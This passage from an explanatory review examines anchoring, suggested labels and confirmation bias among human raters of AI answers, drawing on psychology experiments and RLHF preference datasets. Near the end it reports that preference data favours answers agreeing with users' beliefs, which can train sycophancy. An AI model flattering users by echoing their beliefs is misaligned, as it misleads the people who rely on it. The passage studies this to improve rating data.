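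The chosen reviews may not have worked by reducing anchoring. Three random reviews produced about a third of the improvement in the first food set, which suggests that some of it comes from practice alone. The rest depends on which reviews the rater sees, but a good mix may work by helping her learn to use the scale rather than by cancelling any particular anchor.

### A reference answer and its score

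Some evaluations ask raters to judge answers against a reference answer that already has a score. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested whether this creates an anchor. Each of 77 crowdworkers rated 50 sets of replies from three early chatbots that the researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. Half the groups of raters also saw a human reply with a score of 100 for readability and for coherence, while the other half saw neither the reply nor the score. Raters could enter any number.

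Ratings were closer to 100 in the groups with the anchor. When both questions appeared on one screen, the average was 73 with the anchor and 59 without it. When each question had its own screen, the averages were 69 and 61.

Part of this difference is probably legitimate. On a scale with no fixed top, a rater who knows that a normal human reply counts as 100 has learned what the numbers mean, while a rater in the other group has to invent her own unit. The first rater can also see from the human reply what a good answer looks like. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text, and they call the study exploratory.

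Their results on agreement between raters, measured by intraclass correlation, are more useful. This measure is close to 1 when raters give each item similar scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. With both questions on one screen, the anchor raised agreement from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. With separate screens, it raised agreement on coherence from 0.15 to 0.73, while agreement on readability fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

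A shared anchor brings raters' scores closer together whether or not it is near the right score. High agreement, which developers usually treat as a sign of good data, can therefore be a result of anchoring. Suppose three raters would give an answer 3, 5 and 7 on their own, and the right score is 5. If the software shows them all a suggested score of 6 and each moves halfway toward it, their scores become 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The spread halves from 4 points to 2, but the average rises from the correct 5 to 5.5.

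Higher agreement alone doesn't show that the chatbot raters became less accurate. There was no true score to compare their ratings with, and clearer instructions would also have raised agreement.

### Other people's scores

One large experiment on the effect of seeing other people's ratings took place on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor spent five months giving comments a random first vote. MIT News puts the total at 101,281 comments. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the votes had to be random because a comment with a high score may just be good, in which case later readers would like it whatever its score.

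A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect overall. It attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers correcting what they saw as an unfair score. The slider experiment in the previous section had a similar asymmetry. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that the site may just have had a generally positive culture, which would make downvotes look out of place.

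*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes two later experiments on Reddit, notes that the earlier site ordered comments by time, not score. Better placement on the page therefore can't explain the result. Taylor concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion, and reports little evidence that the fake votes changed who voted, for example by drawing in more cheerful readers.

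Readers could not have known that the first vote was fake, so it was reasonable for them to give it some weight, and by the strict definition not all of this is anchoring. The final scores were still wrong, and the error compounded because each influenced vote became part of the score that the next reader saw. A chain of reviewers who each see the previous verdict could have the same problem. Raters, however, have to score whatever they are given, while these readers chose when to vote. The effect also appeared only for politics, culture and society, and business, and not for economics, IT, fun or general news.

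Scientists who review papers have a job more like a rater's, and the evidence from peer review is mixed. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of other, fictitious reviewers. The other scores influenced them, but it is often sensible to change your mind when several colleagues disagree with you. They also cite a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, described in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020), which found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions. The reviewers in that trial had submitted their own scores before seeing anyone else's, which may have made them less prone to herding.

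### The rater's own first score

Liu and colleagues ran their own trial on a different kind of anchor, the score a reviewer has already given. Authors often complain that reviewers hardly change their scores after reading a rebuttal. Anchoring could be the cause, but so could weak rebuttals or lingering annoyance with authors who made mistakes. So the researchers needed a setting where the reviewer's first impression was clearly wrong and the paper's authors were not to blame.

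Researchers recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, and asked each to review the same fake paper, whose main result was in an animated graph. The control group saw the working animation, which showed a large improvement, while the other group saw only the first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their scores. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the control group.

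After the graph loaded, the reviewers raised their scores to close to those of the control group. Their average score for the paper's evaluation rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, compared with 2.35 in the control group. Their overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the control group. Neither of the remaining differences was close to significant.

The result for the evaluation score is fairly convincing, but the result for the overall score is less informative. Liu and colleagues measured each gap as the chance that a random reviewer from the control group gives a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, where 50% means no gap. For the overall score, this chance was 59% before the revision and 50% after it, but the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 40% to 61%. The data are therefore compatible with both full adjustment and hardly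 any.

Reviewers who weren't confident in their judgement did seem to stay closer to their first score, but there were only 13 of them in each group. The experiment also gave reviewers an unusually strong reason to revise, because the experimenter told them that something had gone wrong and they could see a much better result. A rater who marks a long conversation turn by turn rarely gets such a clear reason to reconsider an earlier score.

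### Suggested labels

The strongest evidence concerns pre-annotation, in which a machine suggests the labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied it in grammar labelling, where annotators mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. Researchers often save time by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that does this labelling automatically.

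Berzak and colleagues created three sets of labels for the same 360 sentences. For the first, one person labelled each sentence from scratch and a second person corrected it. For the second, a person corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and for the third, the output of one called RBG. The researchers randomly assigned who did which job for each sentence. They then scored both parsers against each set by the share of words for which the parser's link and relation both matched the labels.

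| Labels used as the answer key | Turbo's grade | RBG's grade |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels, corrected by another person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score equally well against the human labels. But each clearly outscores the other when the answer key was made by correcting its own output. The people correcting that output must have left in many labels that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Each parser also scores higher against corrections of the other's output than against the human labels, because the two parsers tend to produce some of the same labels.

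The five raters were MIT students with a background in linguistics, two months of training and several months of practice. To approve a label, they had to delete a mark next to it, so they couldn't simply scroll past. They also didn't know whether a person or a parser had produced the labels. That makes excessive trust in machines a less likely explanation than anchoring, although an experienced rater might recognise a parser's typical mistakes.

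Accepting a suggestion is only a problem if the suggestion is worse than what the rater would have done. To check this, a fifth rater who hadn't worked on the sentence compared the versions without knowing their origin. Those raters preferred the human-based labels in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, and in 74% to 85% of the cases where a reviewer had approved a label that only one of the parsers had proposed. When both parsers had proposed the same label, they were almost evenly split. Much of the shift toward labels that both parsers proposed may therefore have been harmless, but approving labels that only one parser proposed did damage the data.

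Judging answers often takes more interpretation than applying grammar rules. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggestions on a more subjective task with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the raters read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people rated each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups got no help, while others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 as a list, as a list that mentioned AI, or already highlighted on the form.

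When the raters worked without help, 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested were each chosen by a majority. With the suggestions highlighted on screen, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The share chosen by all five raters also rose, from 8% to 38%. A researcher who saw only the 38% figure could easily conclude that the task was fairly clear-cut.

Raters found some themes much more often when they had GPT-4's list. For example, they found 19 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data, compared with only 4 without help. This change would give a health department quite a different picture of what motivates people.

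Some of this shift may be improvement rather than bias, because a tired rater with 20 themes to consider will miss some that apply, and a list can remind her of them. The task has no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much was improvement. Raters felt more confident with the suggestions and did no worse on the questions that checked their understanding. They were no faster, so the usual argument for pre-annotation, that it saves time, didn't hold here, though the groups with suggestions had one extra question to answer.

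The experiment does show that labels from raters who saw a model's suggestions can't serve as an independent test of that model. Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against raters who had worked alone and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, again with no change in the model's labels.

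The same could happen when people check the AI raters that now do much of the scoring in training. If a developer asks people to review an AI rater's verdicts, the reviewers will probably agree with many that they wouldn't have reached alone, and the AI rater will look better than it is.

### When raters correct a suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people accept or reject suggestions. Their 2,784 crowdworkers each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Workers typically saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

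The researchers varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong. Some raters had to type in the correct figure when they rejected a suggested one, while others only had to reject it. Half the raters could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

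The early suggestions made no difference. Raters who had seen three wrong figures were no more suspicious of the fourth than raters who had seen three right ones. This counts against the idea that first impressions of an AI system fix how people treat it, at least in a task this short. The bonus made no difference either, which fits the psychology experiments, where payment also had disappointing results.

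Raters who had to type in the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The cause is more likely to be saving effort than anchoring, but the result is similar, because raters accept the suggested value more often than they should.

Raters who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptical raters did. The researchers didn't assign those attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. The kind of error also mattered. Raters caught 82% of misspelt numbers, but only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules of the task. A subtle factual mistake in a chatbot answer is probably closer to the second kind.

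*Bias in the Loop* can't show how strongly suggestions influence ratings, because every rater saw one. The studies by Schroeder and colleagues and by Berzak and colleagues provide better evidence on this, since they included raters who worked without suggestions. Beck and colleagues note that earlier studies that found pre-annotated data to be of high quality often measured quality by agreement between raters, and seeing the same suggestion can inflate that agreement.

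### Which effects are causal, and do they apply to preference pairs?

Some of the studies below give stronger evidence than others that seeing earlier items, other people's scores or suggested labels caused the change in ratings. Their effect sizes are in different units, so a bigger number doesn't necessarily mean a bigger bias.

| What the rater saw | Did chance decide who saw it? | Size of the effect |
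|---|---|---|
| Previous item | Partly: random order, but the same for everyone in a batch | 0.12 standard deviations between following a good and a bad item, with 15 raters |
| Three chosen opening items | Yes | 19% to 24% less avoidable error |
| Reference answer with a score of 100 | Yes, but the text and the number came together | Ratings 8 to 14 points higher |
| A stranger's upvote | Yes | Final ratings 25% higher |
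| Own first score | Yes | No clear effect |
| Suggested label | Yes | Share of the model's labels that raters chose rose from 40% to over 80% |

None of these experiments asked raters to choose the better of two AI answers, so applying them to preference pairs takes some guesswork. The format itself can change judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between them. A student's separate scores and direct choice gave the same result, counting ties, only 60% of the time. The study didn't test for anchoring, but if the format changes ratings that much, it could also change how strongly raters anchor.

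Choosing between two answers may protect against the influence of the previous item. Suppose a very bad answer has just made a rater harsher, so that both answers on the next screen seem worse by an amount c. The gap between them is still (r_A − c) − (r_B − c) = r_A − r_B. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only this gap, her choice shouldn't change. The protection disappears if the developer collects a separate score for each answer and builds the pairs afterwards. Answer A may then have followed an excellent answer and answer B a very bad one, so the difference between their scores will include the bias.

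A suggested winner favours one answer over the other, so its effect doesn't cancel out. The same is true of a colleague's verdict, or a rater's feeling that B is due after a run of A's. The closest evidence for these effects comes from the suggested labels, which had the largest effects, and from the two yes/no tasks, where raters tended to switch answers.

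## What have psychology experiments established about confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias starts with something the rater already believes, unlike the suggested labels in the previous section, which came from outside her. Psychologists have looked for it in the evidence people seek, the weight they give that evidence, and what they remember of it. The support is strongest for biased weighing. The classic experiment on biased search can be explained without assuming bias, and experiments have found biased memory only inconsistently. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and none of them rated AI answers.

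### Which evidence people look for

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

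Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and announce the wrong rule. She would have learned more from 1, 2, 50, which breaks her rule but also gets a "yes". Only six students were right the first time. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which conflicted with their own ideas. The 22 who announced a wrong rule first had tried fewer than four, most of which fitted their ideas. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried fitted that rule more than half the time.

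Wason took this as a failure to test hypotheses properly. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argue that the students used a sensible method that happens to fail in Wason's task. In this method, which they call the positive test strategy, people test an idea by checking cases where they expect it to hold. It fails there because every set that goes up by two also increases, so a positive test can never produce a "no". If the rule had been "three even numbers", the same student could have tried 1, 3, 5, heard "no" and dropped her idea. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have exposed her mistake.

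A rater can make the same mistake. Suppose she suspects that a model gets medical questions wrong, so she checks its medical answers closely and finds errors in a fifth of them. Her suspicion seems confirmed, but the model may make just as many errors about history, which she hasn't checked. She isn't trying to protect her belief, but her comparison is unfair because she looked only where she expected to find errors.

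A more recent experiment does show people favouring a view they have already taken. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants made a choice about what they saw, then could look at the options again before deciding whether to change it. They spent more of this second look on the option they had chosen, especially if they had felt confident, and they tended to stick with their choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw. Raters comparing two long answers also choose what to reread, so they could show the same kind of bias.

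### How people weigh the evidence they get

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the best-known experiment on biased weighing, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared neighbouring states, while the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the outcome.

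On a scale from −8 to 8, students rated how well each study had been done. Supporters preferred the study that found deterrence, and opponents preferred the other one. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found much the same pattern.

| Average rating of how well the study was done | Study finding deterrence | Study finding the opposite |
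|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Lord and colleagues used the term biased assimilation for what they saw as people's tendency to accept evidence they agree with at face value and look for faults in the rest. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect across four studies, using essays on two controversial issues. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) treats the effect as well established.

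The experiment is more famous for a second claim, that the same mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart, but later research has given this little support. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less so, by 1.7. These figures are people's own reports of how their views had changed. Later researchers instead measured attitudes before and after the reading, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of the replications that did so found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that real polarisation happens but is infrequent.

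The original study also had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of reports. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read different combinations of reports, some of them inconclusive. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the published number of participants in their study to 686. Reading two reports in favour of deterrence, rather than two against, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. Across this experiment and two similar ones on gun control and the minimum wage, Guess and Coppock made 24 estimates of how information changed people's views, and 23 were in the direction of the information. These estimates are averages, so some individuals may still have moved the other way.

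So people can call a study poor and still let it change their minds somewhat. That is encouraging for public debate but less so for RLHF, because the effect has replicated for judgements of quality. Developers ask raters how good an answer is, not whether it changed their minds.

### What people remember

*Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* reports a meta-analysis that found only inconsistent evidence that people remember agreeable facts better than disagreeable ones, followed by experiments in which people often remembered unwelcome information fairly well. Social psychologists had long assumed that memory favors agreeable facts, which would strengthen people's beliefs over time even if they read both sides fairly.

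In three experiments of this kind, participants read messages about abortion or gay people in the military. They disapproved of the messages they disagreed with, but remembered them as well as the others, whether they read one side or both. One likely reason is that people read a hostile argument closely to find something wrong with it, and close reading helps memory. Biased weighing could therefore cancel out a bias in memory. A rater also relies less on memory than a voter does, because both answers are usually still on the screen when she decides.

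### How much a prior belief should count

None of this tells us how large the bias is, because people can reasonably draw on what they already know. Bayes' rule gives the standard for how far evidence should move a belief. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a rater is 75% sure that reheated rice is dangerous, her odds are 3 to 1. Suppose she then reads something that is half as likely if the rice is dangerous as if it is safe. Her odds should fall to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. She should still think the rice is probably dangerous, and she isn't biased for thinking so.

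Now suppose she gives the evidence only half its proper weight. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so halving the weight means taking the square root of the ratio. Her odds become 3 × √0.5, or about 2.12, which is a probability of 68%. Full weight would have brought her to 60%, so only the 8-point difference is bias.

Confirmation bias requires giving evidence for a belief more weight than evidence against it. Someone who halves the weight of all evidence is just slow to learn. If a rater is 75% confident in a belief and reads one piece of evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one against it with a ratio of 0.5, the two should cancel out and leave her at 75%. If she gives the opposing evidence only half its weight, which means taking the square root of its ratio, her odds rise from 3 to 3 × 2 × √0.5 = 4.24, or 81%. A colleague who starts at 25%, reads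 the same evidence and halves the weight of the supporting piece instead ends up at 19%. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 62.

### Could the capital punishment students have been rational?

Some of the difference between the ratings in the table may be reasonable rather than a sign of bias. A study with a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake, even if the reader can't find one. Suppose half of all studies are sound and report the truth, while the other half are worthless and report either result at random. A person who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder reads a study that agrees with her. She should put the chance that it is sound at (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 62%. For a study that disagrees with her, the same calculation gives 29%. Someone who is 80% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder should trust the second study more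 than the first.

A fair-minded reader could therefore produce the same pattern of ratings as Lord's students. How much of the gap was bias depends on how justified the students' beliefs were, which the experiment didn't measure. Similarly, when a rater marks down an answer she disagrees with, we can't tell how much of that is bias without knowing how justified her belief is.

This argument justifies different ratings but not polarisation. In the example, each study has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the direction of its result, whoever reads it, so one study on each side should leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. People who use a belief to dismiss a study, and then feel surer of the belief because the study seemed weak, have counted the belief twice.

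Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarisation can be consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence if people disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose two raters are each 50% sure that an answer about rice is accurate, and then learn that it contradicts official food-safety advice. One trusts the agency that wrote the advice and thinks a contradiction is four times as likely if the answer is wrong. The other considers the agency out of date and thinks a contradiction is twice as likely if the answer is right. By Bayes' rule, the first rater's confidence should fall to 20% and the second's should rise to 67%, so they move apart even though neither has weighed the evidence incorrectly.

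The second rater's opinion of the agency may itself be unfair, so the question becomes partly whether that opinion is justified. Even so, we can't conclude that one of two raters is biased just because they disagree about the same answer, or even because their disagreement grows as they read.

Another defence of confirmation bias is that it may be useful. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites research from the past decade suggesting that the bias can improve an individual's decisions. Much of that research models people as simple learning algorithms that choose between options and update their estimates of each option's value. But a bias that helps someone choose well can still distort her estimates of how good the options are, and a developer who trains an AI system on her ratings wants those estimates to be accurate.

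### What a choice does to later evidence

An experiment needs a task with a known correct weight for each piece of evidence to separate bias from reasonable use of prior knowledge. *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks based on averaging. In one, participants saw eight numbers and said whether the mean was above or below 50. They then saw eight more numbers and estimated the mean of all sixteen. The two sets were independent and the same size, so each should count for half of the estimate, regardless of the participant's answer about the first set.

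People gave the second set of numbers more weight when it agreed with their earlier choice than when it contradicted it. For example, if the first eight numbers average 54 and the next eight average 46, the correct answer is 50. A person who has just said "above" and gives the second set only 80% of its proper weight will answer 50.4. The error is small, but it always favours the earlier choice.

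In the other task, participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference line, then saw a second cloud and estimated the average direction of both. The researchers found the same bias. It depended more on what people had chosen than on what the first cloud had shown, which suggests that the act of choosing contributed to it. The samples were small, with 21 people in the number task and 10 in the dot task, though each person did many trials.

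The result suggests that confirmation bias is not only a way of defending cherished opinions, since people have no political stake in a cloud of dots. This makes the effect more relevant to ordinary rating work, where most items are dull. A rater who decides after one paragraph that answer A is better may give too little weight to a mistake in its fourth paragraph, even if she has no feelings about the subject.

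A follow-up by Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, tested whether the same thing happens when the first judgement comes from someone else. Thirty people watched twelve discs appear one after another and estimated the centre of the distribution they came from. After the sixth disc, they either chose left or right themselves or received a cue that was correct 75% of the time. Discs that agreed with the choice or cue had more influence on the final estimate, mainly those shown immediately afterwards. The effect was weaker with the cue. A simulated observer without bias didn't show this difference, so the cue's reliability can't account for it.

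A cue that is usually right resembles a suggested label. The experiment therefore points to a harm besides anchoring, which is that a suggestion may change how a rater interprets whatever comes next. But making their own choice first affected participants more strongly in this task, so a rater's own early verdict isn't automatically safer than a suggestion.

Park and colleagues also recorded brain activity during the task. They found that the brain registered contradicting discs just as precisely as the others, but this information had less influence on the answer. Since the information isn't lost, they think people may be able to correct the bias deliberately. The recordings don't show that people can do this. A later section covers methods researchers have tried.

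Choices can also distort confidence. *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* (Michel and Peters, 2020) describes an experiment in which people saw two striped patterns on top of each other and picked the one with the higher contrast. Some pairs had contrasts of 50% and 30%, and others had the same ratio at 25% and 15%. People were about equally accurate on both, but they felt more confident about the higher-contrast pairs. They seem to have based their confidence on the strength of the evidence for their choice and largely ignored the evidence for the alternative.

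If this carries over to preference pairs, a rater may mark "A is much better" because A is impressive, even when B is nearly as good. Asking her to explain the rating might not reveal the problem. In another experiment Michel and Peters describe, the experimenter secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to a questionnaire about moral principles. Most participants (69%) missed at least one change, and they tended to argue for the position the altered form attributed to them. So even if a rater explains her rating fluently, the explanation is weak evidence that she chose the rating for the reason she gives.

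### How misread evidence builds up

The bias in a single judgement may be small, but it can compound when a person carries a belief from one judgement to the next. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. When a signal contradicts her current belief, she sometimes misreads it as support. She doesn't know that she does this, so she updates her belief as though she had read the signal correctly.

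Suppose a person is judging whether hypothesis A or B is true from signals that are each right 75% of the time, and she misreads half of the signals that contradict her current belief. She starts undecided, so she reads the first signal correctly, and it favours A. The second also seems to favour A, so she calculates odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 and is 90% sure of A. But she may have misread the second signal. The probability that she would see two signals for A is 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656 if A is true and 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.156 if B is true. The correct odds are therefore about 4.2 to 1, or 81%, so she is overconfident after only two signals.

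More evidence doesn't always correct her belief. If she starts on the wrong side, 75 in every 100 signals point to the truth, but she misreads half of those. She then sees about 37 signals against her belief and 63 for it, so she becomes surer with every batch. With these numbers, about 13% of people would end up almost certain of the false hypothesis, however many signals they saw, whereas nobody would without the misreading. Rabin and Schrag also show that a person who still leans only weakly toward a hypothesis after a great deal of evidence may be more likely to be wrong than right. To remain so unsure, she must have recognized a lot of contradicting evidence, and she has probably misread more of it.

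A rater could form a belief like this about a type of answer, or about a particular model if she can recognise its answers. If every rater sees the model's worst answers first, they may all form the same low opinion of it and let that opinion influence how they read later answers, which would make the error systematic.

Some evidence suggests that first impressions last among professionals. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) studied equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Analysts' forecasts were too optimistic for firms that had done particularly well in the year before the analyst began to follow them, and too pessimistic for firms that had done particularly badly. Because the analysts formed these impressions themselves instead of being assigned them at random, other differences between the firms could have contributed. Still, the pattern appeared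 even though analysts have expertise, strong incentives and regular feedback from actual earnings. Raters seldom get such feedback, because most open-ended answers never receive a true score.

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found a related pattern in an experiment on financial advice, where clients' first impressions of an adviser affected how they judged later advice. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory use unclear signals to reinforce their current beliefs. Clear signals leave less room for this, so raters who can check an answer against a known fact should be less prone to confirmation bias, just as they are less prone to anchoring.

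## Do people who judge AI answers favour what they already believe?

Raters probably do favour answers that match their beliefs to some extent, but few studies can show it because researchers rarely ask raters what they believe before rating starts. These beliefs may be about the subject of the answer, the model that wrote it, or the rater's own earlier choice. The evidence below comes partly from real preference data and partly from freelancers and crowdworkers who checked facts, judged a model's answers or compared video clips.

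### Confidence in a model's wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how people check answers they can't easily verify. Over several weeks, they gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 hard questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct at three points: before any help, after reading the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but the researchers told participants only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

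The study mainly tested whether a list of research questions written by GPT-4 would help people check its answers. The list didn't help, as participants who had it got 73% of the questions right on average and those without it got 74%. Participants spent about 16 hours each on research but did no better than if they had copied GPT-4's answer every time, which would have scored 75%.

In a further analysis they hadn't planned, Recchia and colleagues found that participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. They interpret this as confirmation bias, suggesting that people came to believe the answer was probably right and then let any information that supported part of it raise their confidence in the whole. Some participants' explanations fit this interpretation. One wrote that nothing in the research specifically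 contradicted the AI's answer, so the AI had to be correct.

### Could the rise in confidence be reasonable?

Part of this rise in confidence could be reasonable. Participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of GPT-4's answer. Her research turns up a contradiction 30% of the time when the answer is wrong, and 5% of the time when it is right, because she sometimes misreads a source. If she finds no contradiction, then by Bayes' rule her confidence should rise to about 80%. If the answer is wrong, she has become more confident in it through bad luck rather than bias.

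This explains why confidence would rise on some wrong answers, but not why it would rise on average. In the 30% of wrong cases where she finds a contradiction, her confidence should drop to 33%, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 66%. With other numbers too, research should on average make people less confident in false answers if they judge the strength of their evidence correctly. The participants became more confident, so they probably misjudged their evidence, unless the 12 questions were unusually misleading.

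The mistake could also have come from participants' overconfidence in their research skills, without confirmation bias. Suppose a participant expects to catch half of GPT-4's errors but actually catches one in ten. She will read too much into finding nothing, and her average confidence in wrong answers will rise from 75% to 79%, even if she doesn't favour evidence that agrees with her. This explanation is plausible because the questions were very hard for non-experts. Even among the research questions GPT-4 suggested for the 12 wrong answers, experts thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

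The research still helped somewhat. The odds participants gave GPT-4's answer grew by roughly twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong. They were picking up some information about its errors, but not enough.

Everyone in the main experiment saw GPT-4's answer, so we can't tell how much of the rise that answer caused. It would have helped a lot to have a second group research the same questions without seeing it. If that group had also drifted toward the wrong answers, the online sources would be the cause.

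An earlier experiment by the same team offers a little more support for confirmation bias. 192 people answered hard questions after chatting with a language model, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the same paper, that the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. If people had fixed on the model's answer and ignored the alternative, an argument for the other side should help when the model was wrong. But anything that made people trust the model less would also help then, and would make them less accurate when the model was right.

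### The user's belief and the rater's own

The participants in those experiments judged whether an answer was correct, and none of their judgements were used to train a model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence from real preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like Bradley–Terry, except that the gap between the two rewards is a weighted sum of these features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it hadn't seen, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

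Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

The analysis looks at the user's beliefs, and the dataset doesn't record the rater's, so this result doesn't show that raters like hearing what they already believe, although it is often read that way. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A rater who is sure that people have landed on the moon might still choose an answer that humours a user who doubts it, because she is imagining what that user would find helpful. Choices like this would train a model to be sycophantic without any confirmation bias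 on the rater's part.

Another problem is that users are often right. When a user's claim is true, an answer that agrees with it is usually better, and the formula can account for this only to the extent that GPT-4 correctly identified the more truthful answer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta studied this second problem in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI rater to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The datasets were HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

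| Claim made by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
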